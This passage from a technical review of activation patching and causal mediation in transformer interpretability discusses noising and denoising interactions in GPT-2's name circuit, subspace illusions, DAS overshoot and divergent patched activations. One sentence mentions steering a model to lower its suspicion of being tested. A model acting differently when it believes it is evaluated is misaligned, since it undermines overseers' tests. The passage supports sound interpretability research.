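Y(a, M(a′)) is the output when the input is a but the mediator takes the value it would have under a′. Researchers can compute this in a network with one extra run, but they normally can't observe it in people. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which may itself affect their recovery. To measure the effect that passes through aspirin, a researcher would have to withhold the drug from each patient and supply as much aspirin as that patient would have taken with the drug. But the researcher can learn that amount only by giving the patient the drug, after which the patient is no longer untreated.

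Randomization does not solve this. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) considers an experiment that randomizes only the treatment, with a binary mediator and outcome. Even with unlimited data, the range of average indirect effects consistent with the results always includes zero, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the effect is positive or negative.

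Separate experiments that measure the effect of the treatment on the mediator and the effect of the mediator on the outcome are also not enough to identify the average indirect effect. *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2022) gives a case in which both average effects are 0.2 but the average indirect effect is −0.2. This could happen if the treatment switches on the mediator only for 20 percent of people, all of whom the mediator harms by one unit, while another 40 percent would gain one unit from the mediator.

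Researchers usually fill the gap with assumptions, including cross-world independence, which requires Y(a, m), the outcome under treatment a with the mediator set to m, to be independent of M(a′), the value the mediator would take under a different treatment. Andrews and Didelez call this assumption "impossible to verify, even in principle" without making other equally problematic assumptions, since nobody receives both treatments at once. They show how it could fail using a hypothetical gene, with knee replacement surgery as the treatment, walking speed as the mediator and quality of life as the outcome. Without surgery, the gene slows walking. With surgery, it no longer affects walking, because the joint is artificial, but it causes worse scarring and so lowers quality of life. The gene therefore links walking speed without surgery to quality of life with surgery, but doesn't confound the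 two within either world. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that no physical experiment can ensure the assumption holds.

Andrews and Didelez note that checking it would take a crossover trial without carryover effects, in which a person receives one treatment, returns to exactly the previous state and then receives the other. Rerunning a network with fixed weights meets this condition, because the network retains nothing from one run to the next. Imai and colleagues propose a crossover design for people that works much like a patch. The experimenter first observes the mediator under one treatment, then switches the treatment while holding the mediator at the observed value.

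Full control therefore replaces the cross-world assumption with a measurement, but Imai and colleagues' design still needs an exclusion restriction. Overwriting an attention head's output satisfies this restriction by construction when the mediator is that output, but not when the mediator is a concept the output supposedly represents.

### The residual stream as a bypass

Every component of a transformer can be bypassed, because information can reach the output by other routes. Patching head h₁ changes only the h₁(x) term of the sum x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … that the attention step passes on. The original x and the other heads' contributions stay the same, so later layers receive a mixture of information from both inputs.

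Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that noising measures the denoising effect plus INT, and related the size of INT to the curvature of the computation downstream. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and δ_B the change in the bypass. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs.

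A one-dimensional example shows where this comes from. Suppose the component and the bypass each contribute 0 on the corrupted input and 1 on the clean input, and the output is the square of their sum. The output is then 0 in the corrupted run, 1 in each mixed run and 4 in the clean run. The denoising effect is 1, the noising effect is 3 and INT is 2, which is the second derivative of the square. If the output were the sum itself, the second derivative would be zero and both effects would equal 1.

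Transformers contain many nonlinear operations, such as the rescaling before each layer and the softmax that sets attention weights, so there is no general reason to expect INT to be zero. It can still be small if the two inputs are so similar that δ_M and δ_B are small.

### Interactions in the name circuit

The name task is a good place to study interactions because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what many of the heads do. They identified a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups that together find the names, discard any that repeat and output the one that remains. They traced the circuit backward from the output with path patching. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, but path patching replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes to later components, so it can show whether one head acts on the output directly or by changing what another head attends to.

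Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted sentences. The table gives one head from each group, with effects in logits. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. Small discrepancies in the sums come from rounding.

| Group (number of heads) | Role | Example | Denoising | Noising | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
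| Duplicate token (3) | Detect that a name has appeared before | L3H0 | 0.000 | 0.544 | +0.544 |
| Previous token (2) | Copy information about a name to the next position | L4H11 | 0.001 | 0.451 | +0.451 |
| Induction (4) | Use that copied information to detect the repeat | L5H5 | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
| S-inhibition (4) | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name | L8H6 | −0.021 | 1.214 | +1.236 |
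| Name mover (3) | Copy the remaining name to the output | L9H9 | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| Negative name mover (2) | Lower the score of the name they attend to | L10H7 | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |
| Backup name mover (8) | Mostly take over when the name movers fail | L10H10 | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |

Inserting L9H9's clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Replacing that output in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294, which ranks twelfth. The rankings differ even more for L9H6, another name mover. Its denoising effect of 1.085 ranks second, but its noising effect of −0.473 ranks 142nd. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that L9H6 hurts performance on the task.

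The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. L5H5 has almost no denoising effect, because the corrupted sentence has no repeated name and the rest of the circuit cannot use the signal. In the clean run, later heads depend on that signal, and replacing it lowers the metric by more than one logit.

Neither measure recovers the whole circuit. The 26 heads with the largest noising effects include all nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads, but some backup heads that behave like name movers rank as low as 128th. Denoising ranks those backup heads between 4th and 12th, but leaves out eight of those nine earlier heads.

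For this reason, Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report and interpret interactions instead of trying to remove them. A strongly negative INT can indicate redundancy, and a positive INT with a denoising effect near zero can indicate a head that works only in combination with others. The paper cites epidemiology, where researchers already study interactions for their own sake. In one study of a stomach infection, alcohol appeared to raise the risk in younger people and lower it in older ones.

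Denoising measures what a head adds when everything else is in its corrupted state, so the "pure indirect effect" still depends on context, despite its name. Noising keeps everything else in its clean state, which is closer to the situation that a reliance claim describes, but in the OR circuit it gives zero for a component that is active and sufficient. L9H9's contribution is either 2.575 or 0.294, depending on which context the researcher chooses.

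Interpreting interactions also requires some prior knowledge. In the name circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues could compare the signs of INT with roles that Wang and colleagues had established independently. They warn that when functions are spread across many components, each interaction will mix several relationships.

### When the interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how often the choice of direction matters by ranking the heads by each measure in several models and tasks, then computing the correlation between the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the name task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. It was 0.603 on a test of gender bias and 0.513 on a task that asks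 for a year later than a given one. In some larger models the correlation was much lower, at 0.15 on the name task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 on the year task in GPT-2 XL.

This fits the curvature result, since similar prompts make both δ_M and δ_B small. It also explains why a 2020 study of gender bias found nearly equal effects in the two directions after changing only a pronoun. Researchers use transformers compiled from programs as test cases, but interactions are zero in most of them, so good agreement there does not show that ordinary models will behave the same way.

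Using very similar prompts changes what the experiment can detect. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, both prompts contain a repeated name, and noising ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26. When the corrupted names are unrelated, noising ranks one of these heads, L5H5, second. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which misses any component that represents only that the answer should be a country. The corrupted prompt is part of the estimand, so a paper that reports a head's effect without describing that prompt leaves the quantity undefined.

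### Patching two heads together

Researchers often measure heads one at a time and then combine the results into an account of a circuit. This works only if the effects are additive. For two heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the joint noising effect as the sum of the separate effects plus a cross-interaction. Replacing L8H6 alone has an effect of 1.214, and replacing L5H5 alone has an effect of 1.082. Their cross-interaction is −0.503, so replacing both has an effect of about 1.79 instead of 2.30. L8H6 depends on information from L5H5, so the simple sum counts part of the damage twice.

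A circuit of 26 heads contains about 67 million groups of two or more, and each group can have its own interaction, which is too many to measure in a large model. Single-head scores do not narrow the search much, because one INT value combines a head's interactions with everything else. For example, the negative name movers and the heads that detect repeats both have positive INT, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs.

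Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain what single-site patching, which changes one component at a time, cannot distinguish. Let u be the output of an upstream head and v the output of a downstream head that reads from it, with both equal to 0 in the clean run. Suppose that when a researcher changes u, the downstream head recomputes to v = u. Compare two hypotheses about the logit difference:

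Y = u + v, and Y = u + v + u(v − u).

If the researcher sets u to 1, v also becomes 1 and both hypotheses predict 2. If the researcher patches only v, u stays at 0 and both hypotheses predict v. Single-site patching can't distinguish the hypotheses, however much data it produces, because the extra term is zero in every state it can reach. If the researcher sets u = 1 and v = 3 together, the predictions are 4 and 6.

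The difference matters when reusing a measured effect. Under both hypotheses, changing v from 0 to 3 adds 3 when the upstream head is clean. With u held at 1, the same change still adds 3 under the first hypothesis but 6 under the second.

The problem gets worse with more components. Suppose each component is a single number, the connections between components are linear, and hypotheses can include terms up to the third degree. With two components, single-site patching can determine 7 of the 10 independent terms, leaving 30 percent undetermined. With five components, it can determine 16 of 56, leaving 71.4 percent undetermined.

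Connections in real models are not perfectly linear, so single-site patching can reveal something about these interactions. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In every run, single-site patching could in principle distinguish all the hypotheses in this class. But in 171 runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both sites instead of one. They chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and it estimates how visible an interaction would be without testing whether the models have one.

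They then tested directly whether one head's effect carries over when another head changes. The test is a four-point contrast,

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0),

where the experimenter forces both outputs and 0 again stands for a clean value. It has the same form as INT, but it varies one other head instead of the whole bypass. If T is zero, the downstream head's effect is the same whether the upstream head is clean or changed.

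Kadu and colleagues paired four S-inhibition heads with three name movers and tested 256 combinations of outputs in each run. In the median run, the root mean square of T was 0.007 logits, or 2.62 percent of the name mover's typical effect. The usual assumption held well on average here, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4 percent. Single-site data would not have been enough to predict this, because a cubic model fitted to such data missed T by a median of 7.45 logits, while guessing zero missed by 0.010.

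A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small contrast in all eight sentence templates. A planned comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of those heads' contrasts were too close to numerical noise. Kadu and colleagues therefore still describe the result as exploratory.

This is compatible with the interaction of −2.281 for L9H9. Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed everything outside L9H9 at once, while Kadu and colleagues changed one S-inhibition head and fixed the name mover's output. S-inhibition heads act by changing what the name movers attend to and therefore what they write, so fixing the output blocks this effect. Kadu and colleagues' test shows that the two heads' outputs combine almost additively when the experimenter sets both.

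### What averages over prompts hide

Researchers usually report patching effects as averages over many prompts, and an average may not describe any of them. Suppose a component forms an OR circuit with the rest of the model on half the prompts and an AND circuit on the other half. Its average noising and denoising effects are both 0.5, and its average INT is zero. The component therefore seems to contribute half a unit whatever the rest of the model does, even though on every prompt it contributes either one unit or nothing, depending on the rest of the model.

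For 22 of the 26 heads in the name circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the average effect. The name mover L10H0 has an average effect of 0.821 and a standard deviation of about 1.05, so if the effects are roughly normally distributed, the effect is negative on about one prompt in five. The 95 percent confidence interval extends only 0.065 on either side of the average because there were 1,000 pairs. It describes uncertainty about the average, not how much prompts differ.

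Sometimes the variation follows an identifiable property of the prompts. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes a feature, meaning a learned pattern in the activations, that seemed important to the whole name task but turned out to be involved only when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The note also reports a similar problem with steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations to change its behavior. On a set of questions about gun rights, stronger steering smoothly increased the average response but pushed the model the wrong way on a significant fraction of questions.

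Some studies average the inserted activations as well as the measured effects. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) scores attention heads on tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. For each head, it inserts the head's average activation over clean prompts into a corrupted prompt and measures the change in the probability of the right answer. The head's score is the average of these changes over prompts and over all the datasets. A head with a large effect on one task can therefore get the same score as a head with a small effect on every task. The inserted average also may not match the head's activation on any real prompt.

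The note on population statistics recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean, which would expose much of this. Splitting the prompts by a feature chosen in advance, such as the order of the names, would help explain it. The note warns against testing many splits or discarding prompts until the variance falls, because a researcher who tries enough subsets will probably find one in which the effect looks consistent.

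## Does a patch act only through the variable it is meant to change?

Most reliance claims concern a variable that an activation supposedly represents, such as the position of a name or the harmfulness of a request. A researcher can change that variable only by changing the activation. In instrumental-variable terms, the patch is the instrument, the represented variable is the treatment, and the model's behavior is the outcome.

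### The patch as an instrument

Suppose a patch changes the represented variable by π, each unit of the variable changes the output by β, and the patch also changes the output by γ through other routes. If these effects add up, the researcher measures

βπ + γ.

Random assignment is not a problem here, because the researcher can run the same prompt with and without the patch. But the patch might leave the variable unchanged (π = 0), in which case there is no first stage, or it might affect the output in some other way (γ ≠ 0), which violates exclusion.

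The analogy with economics fails at the first stage, which is the patch's effect on the variable. Angrist could use military service records to measure how much the draft lottery raised enlistment without looking at anyone's earnings, but nobody has comparable records of what a model represents. Researchers often infer that a patch changed the variable because the output changed as expected, but the output is the outcome they are trying to explain. An effect of 5 on the output could come entirely through the variable (βπ = 5 and γ = 0) or entirely through other paths (π = 0 and γ = 5). Researchers therefore need to measure the patch's effect on the variable separately from its effect on the output.

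Philosophers have a stricter standard for interventions than economists have for instruments. In 2003 James Woodward proposed four conditions that a manipulation of X must meet to reveal X's effect on Y. It must change X, override X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be independent of any other cause of Y that bypasses X. The first, third and fourth correspond to an instrument's first stage, exclusion and random assignment. The second goes further, and the draft lottery fails it because many men would have served whatever their number. A patch fully controls the activation it overwrites, but it may not control the variable it is meant to change, since the network could store a second copy of that variable elsewhere.

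An intervention is "fat-handed" if it changes several causes of the outcome at once. Edits with sparse autoencoders are an example. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates an activation h as a weighted sum of learned directions, with most weights at zero on any given input. It writes h = b + Dz + e, where b is a constant, the columns of D are the directions, z holds the weights and e is the part it fails to reproduce. A researcher who wants to change one weight might replace h with b + Dz′, but this also deletes e. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give an edit that keeps the error,

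h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

If z′ = z, this edit leaves the model unchanged, while substituting b + Dz can change its output even without an intended edit. Keeping e avoids that side effect, but the chosen direction may still represent more than the researcher thinks. The same concern applies when researchers steer a model to reduce its suspicion that it is being tested.

### The subspace illusion

Many researchers believe that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, so they patch along one direction instead of replacing a whole activation. Let h_b be the activation on the base prompt, h_s the activation on the source prompt and v a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

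h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v.

This gives the base activation the source's value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that such a patch works only if v has two properties. The two prompts must differ along v, or the patch changes nothing, and changes along v must be able to affect the output. A direction that encodes a feature the model uses has both properties, but so does the sum of two unrelated directions, one disconnected and one dormant. The prompts differ along the disconnected direction, but it has no effect on the output. Changes along the dormant direction could affect the output, but ordinary prompts do not vary along it.

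In an example network with two coordinates, u tracks the input but does not affect anything downstream. The output is 5w, where w is the other coordinate and is always 0. The base activation (u, w) is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0).

| Patch | Resulting activation (u, w) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along u | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along w | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 5 |
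| Along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −5 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

The difference between the two activations is (2, 0). Its projection onto (1, 1)/√2 has length √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the base activation. This raises the output from 0 to 5, although the output is 0 on both prompts without the patch. The patch takes the difference in u and adds half of it to w, but the intact network has no connection from u to w. In the notation used for the instrument, the whole effect of 5 is γ.

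In that example, the patched output matches neither prompt's ordinary output, which might alert a careful researcher. Makelov and colleagues constructed a network where the output looks exactly right. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third value carries the signal, and the first is disconnected. Patching from an input x′ along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values to

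((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

and the output becomes (x′ − x) + x = x′. This is the output that the network would give on the source input, yet h₃ has not changed.

### Distributed alignment search and the name task

Researchers usually learn these directions instead of guessing them. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a simple causal model of the task. For the name task, this causal model might have one variable for whether the repeated name came first. The researcher works out what the answer would be if that variable took its value from the source prompt, then trains a patch to produce that answer.

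Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the patch as

W⁻¹[(I − D)Wh_b + DWh_s].

The learned matrix W expresses the activation in new coordinates. The diagonal matrix D has ones for the coordinates assigned to the variable and zeros for the rest, so the patch takes the assigned coordinates from the source and the others from the base. Training adjusts W to make the predicted answer more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer.

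DAS therefore chooses the instrument by its effect on the outcome. An economist who searched thousands of possible instruments for the one that had the largest effect on earnings would have reason to doubt that it affected earnings only through schooling.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for name position in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads write this information to the residual stream in layers 7 and 8, and the name movers read it in later layers. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8 sits between them but contributes little to the task. It maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer have no effect on its output.

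The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100 percent, the average difference is zero, and above that the model tends to favor the wrong name. The "readable part" of the direction is the part that survives the compression for the MLP, and the part that can affect where three name mover heads attend for the residual stream.

| What the patch replaced | MLP hidden layer | Residual stream after layer 8 |
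|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its readable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the remaining part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the learned MLP direction removes almost half of the model's preference, while replacing the entire hidden layer slightly strengthens it. Most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part of the direction, which does nothing on its own. The two-coordinate example shows the same pattern. Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting to particular sentences does not explain the result. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

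The residual stream direction, by contrast, kept most of its effect when the part that the name movers cannot read was removed. It was also similar to the direction that most affects where the name movers attend (a cosine similarity of about 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions), and the heads known to produce the position signal write to it. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything computed at a position passes through it. When an MLP layer is patched, the ordinary signal can still bypass it.

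Makelov and colleagues expect illusory directions to be common, since any unused MLP between two parts of a circuit is likely to contain one. They found similar directions in GPT-2 XL, where patching along one changed a recalled fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. This may explain why editing one layer's weights can change a fact even if the layer does not seem to store it. They showed that in many middle layers such an edit is close to a patch along one direction, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

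### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the label and the evidence. They first take the test that removes the disconnected part of a direction and apply it to h₃ in the three-value network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues treat as faithful. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching along h₃, which is (0, 0, 1), gives an output of 5. Patching with only its readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8, so the test appears to reject a direction that is faithful.

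This result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and after rescaling, the readable part gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. Rescaling closes the gap, which Wu and colleagues expected it to widen. The illusory direction also passes, because this network's output reads only one direction and the readable part of any direction lies along it. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. In GPT-2's MLP, where the output reads 768 dimensions, the test can separate good directions from bad ones.

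Wu and colleagues object to the metric used in the GPT-2 evidence. Patching the MLP direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7 percent but produced the predicted answer on only 4.2 percent of pairs, which they interpret as finding no relevant structure. They note that lowering a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 also halves the logit difference. That example is extreme, since the average difference on this task is about 3.5 and the patch reduces it by roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that several components usually share a signal, and that three with effects of this size would together change the answer.

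Both groups concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about position. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached 70 percent accuracy in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. A researcher would have rejected the MLP direction based on accuracy alone, but might have accepted it based on the logit difference alone.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so a patch only had to produce the source's answer for that pair. Many directions could do that without generalizing to other facts.

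The two sides also disagree about what counts as the model's real computation. Wu and colleagues compare the toy network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways, and would regard confirmed cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the coordinates of their toy network makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one. They also consider whether the MLP has two real signals that normally cancel, but think this unlikely because the direction exists even with random weights and exact cancellation would be a strange thing for a model to learn. Atticus Geiger co-authored both Wu and colleagues' reply and the conference version of the paper it answers, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

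The label matters little for a claim about what the model relies on. If two signals in the MLP cancel on every ordinary prompt, the unmodified model does not use either one to choose a name. Patching along the direction may still show what the model could be made to do.

### Why a learned part can exceed the whole

In the name task, the learned residual stream direction also had a larger effect (140.7 percent) than the whole activation that contains it (123.6 percent). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this happens and why DAS tends to produce it.

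Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the two activations, and let g be the gradient, which shows how the output responds to small changes in the activation. For small changes, a patch along a direction d has the effect

(g·d)(d·Δ).

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to d, and the second is how much the prompts differ along d. The effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to g·Δ, the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the other directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign. In the two-coordinate example, the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 have effects of 5 and −5, and the whole activation has an effect of 0.

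For a single pair of prompts, the largest effect of any one direction is

½(g·Δ + |g||Δ|),

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between g and Δ. This maximum exceeds g·Δ unless g and Δ point the same way. In the example, g = (0, 5) and Δ = (2, 0), so the maximum is ½(0 + 5 × 2) = 5. A search that rewards larger effects would find exactly the direction (1, 1)/√2.

DAS normally trains with cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the predicted answer becomes more probable. Until that probability is close to 1, a larger effect keeps lowering the loss, even after the patch's effect exceeds what the network itself produces. If Δ and g are at an angle θ, and all pairs share the same g up to scale, the patch's maximum effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle at the readout, the last activation before the output. The median was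 79.7 degrees on tasks with two possible answers, which gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the effect of the whole activation.

The readout is a useful place to test the theory because replacing the whole activation there has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this the total effect, T. Across fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations. The median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained from the same initial directions with a squared error that penalized any departure from T, the median effect was within 3 percent of T, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

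They also checked whether the excess came from a fat-handed comparison. Some grammar tasks changed both a noun and its number, as in "senators" and "minister". If changing the noun pushed the output in the opposite direction from changing the number, patching everything would understate the effect of number. New pairs that changed only the number gave nearly the same excess, and changing only the noun had no effect on average.

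Inside the network, the correct reference is the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place, because one place usually accounts for only part of T. In six smaller models, DAS significantly exceeded this reference at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. For example, when Qwen2.5-0.5B was given a review containing "I cherished it", replacing the whole activation at "cherished" in layer 10 moved the model's verdict by 0.09 T, but patching the learned direction moved it by 0.86 T. Most of the difference came from attention, because the patch made later heads attend more to that word. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their original values, the learned direction's effect dropped to 0.09 T. Training the direction with a squared error loss that targets the whole activation's effect again removed most of the excess.

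On CausalGym, a benchmark with 29 grammar tasks, DAS has a median score two to three times that of replacing the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps and concluded that the lead reflects this excess and does not show that DAS found better locations. An apparent excess can also be unreliable. Another group had reported a sentiment direction that scored 109.8 percent, where the whole activation scores 100. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code, they got 114.7 percent, with an interval from 85.0 to 137.4, which includes 100.

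They recommend a check with three steps for any learned effect:

1. Replace the whole activation at the same place and measure the effect, with an interval. Try this alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and keep whichever setting gives the larger effect on the training pairs.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
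3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

They also suggest repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. All of this takes at most five patched runs per test pair and no further training.

### States the network never produces

The patched activation (0, 1) in the two-coordinate example is also one that no prompt produces. Grant and colleagues call such activations divergent and argue that common interventions routinely create them. Suppose a model's activations fill a disk of radius r centered at the origin. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), the result is (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and therefore outside the disk. For any shape except a box aligned with the patched coordinates, some pair of activations will produce a patched activation outside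 the shape.

In tests on real models, three methods produced activations that were farther from the natural ones, as a group, than two sets of natural activations were from each other. The methods were adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and a version of DAS.

Divergence can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix W, a patch that adds a vector v with Wv = 0 does not change the product. Later computation might also depend only on a coordinate's sign, so a patch that changes only its size makes no difference. Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim. Adding v does not affect a claim about the layer's output, but it could mislead a researcher studying how individual values contribute to that output.

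Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs. Their example is a network with four inputs and three hidden units. Each hidden unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network assigns an input to class A if the hidden units' outputs sum to more than zero.

| Activation | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|
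| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched toward A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched toward A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The patch adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and turns both B activations into A. This output supports the hypothesis, but for the first B activation, the patch succeeds only because it activates the third hidden unit, which is never active on a natural input.

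A hidden pathway can also have effects that the researcher's test prompts do not reveal. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. The network classifies the patched activation as A when that number is below 0.75 and as C when it is above. Without the patch, the network never chooses C when the number is below 1. A researcher who tested the patch only in contexts below 0.75 would miss the abnormal behavior between 0.75 and 1.

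Their remedy adds a term to the training loss that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. Suppose a patch should produce an activation in which one variable has the value p and another has the value q. The researcher finds natural activations with those values and averages them to get a target, h*. The added loss for a patched activation ĥ is

½|ĥ − h*|² − ½cos(ĥ, h*),

which is smallest when ĥ equals the target. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, a version applied only to the relevant directions cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, again with accuracy above 99 percent. The directions it found also worked better on classes that were absent from training.

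Grant and colleagues acknowledge that less divergence does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell which divergences are harmful. A loss that pulls patches toward averages can also pull them toward another unnatural state. In their example, the average of the two natural A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which no input produces. Its score is 0, so the network would not assign it to class A.

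### Four tests and their blind spots

Comparing a patch with the whole activation is easy and requires no theory of what the activation represents. It exposes the two-coordinate illusion, where the patch has an effect of 5 and the reference has an effect of 0. However, the comparison measures only the size of an effect, so it can miss a misleading patch. In the three-value network, the illusory patch and the whole activation both give x′. In Grant and colleagues' example, the patched scores average 0.375, exactly what copying the two natural A activations would give. A patch can also exceed the reference and still follow a direction the model uses, as the residual stream direction in the name task apparently does.

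A first-stage measurement tests whether the patch changed the intended variable, using something other than the final output. A probe is the obvious choice, but it must not read along the patched direction. The patch sets the value along that direction to the source's value, so a probe that reads along it would always indicate success. In the two-coordinate example, a probe on u would show that the variable moved only halfway, from −1 to 0.

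Another option is to measure what later components receive. Makelov and colleagues did this for the MLP in GPT-2 by projecting its output onto the direction that guides the name movers' attention. The MLP's output barely distinguished the two name orders before the patch, but distinguished them strongly afterward, in the reverse direction. The patch therefore changed the position signal that the name movers receive, and it may have affected the answer mostly through position. This doesn't show that the MLP normally supplies the signal, because a successful first stage shows only that a patch can set a variable from a given place.

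Researchers can test exclusion more directly by listing properties that the patch should leave unchanged and checking them. RAVEL, a benchmark on facts about entities, includes a score that rewards a method for changing one attribute, such as a city's language, without changing others. Replacing the whole activation does badly on such tests because it transfers every attribute at once, so it isolates a variable poorly, though it is a good reference for the size of an effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues also suggest comparing the patch with random edits of the same size to see how much of its effect comes from disturbing the activation at all. These checks cover only the properties and contexts that the researcher thought to include.

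On-distribution checks compare patched activations with natural ones, either by distance or by looking for units that are active only after the patch. They would catch all three of the small examples, since each illusory patch creates an activation that no input produces. But they can also flag harmless divergence. More seriously, they can miss a fat-handed patch when two properties always change together in the researcher's prompts, because a patch that changes both can still produce natural activations. A check at one location also cannot show that the whole network is in a natural state, since any patch mixes activations from two prompts.

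## What does removing a component show?

Ablation compares a model with a version that lacks one component. Later layers still require an input in place of the component's output, so the researcher has to supply replacement values. The choice of values determines which counterfactual the experiment tests.

### What to put in the component's place

Let A(x) be the component's activation on prompt x. Researchers commonly use four replacements.

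| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The component adds nothing to the residual stream |
| Mean | The average of A over a reference set of prompts | The component gives the same typical output on every prompt |
| Resample | A(x′) for a randomly chosen prompt x′ | The component responds to an unrelated prompt |
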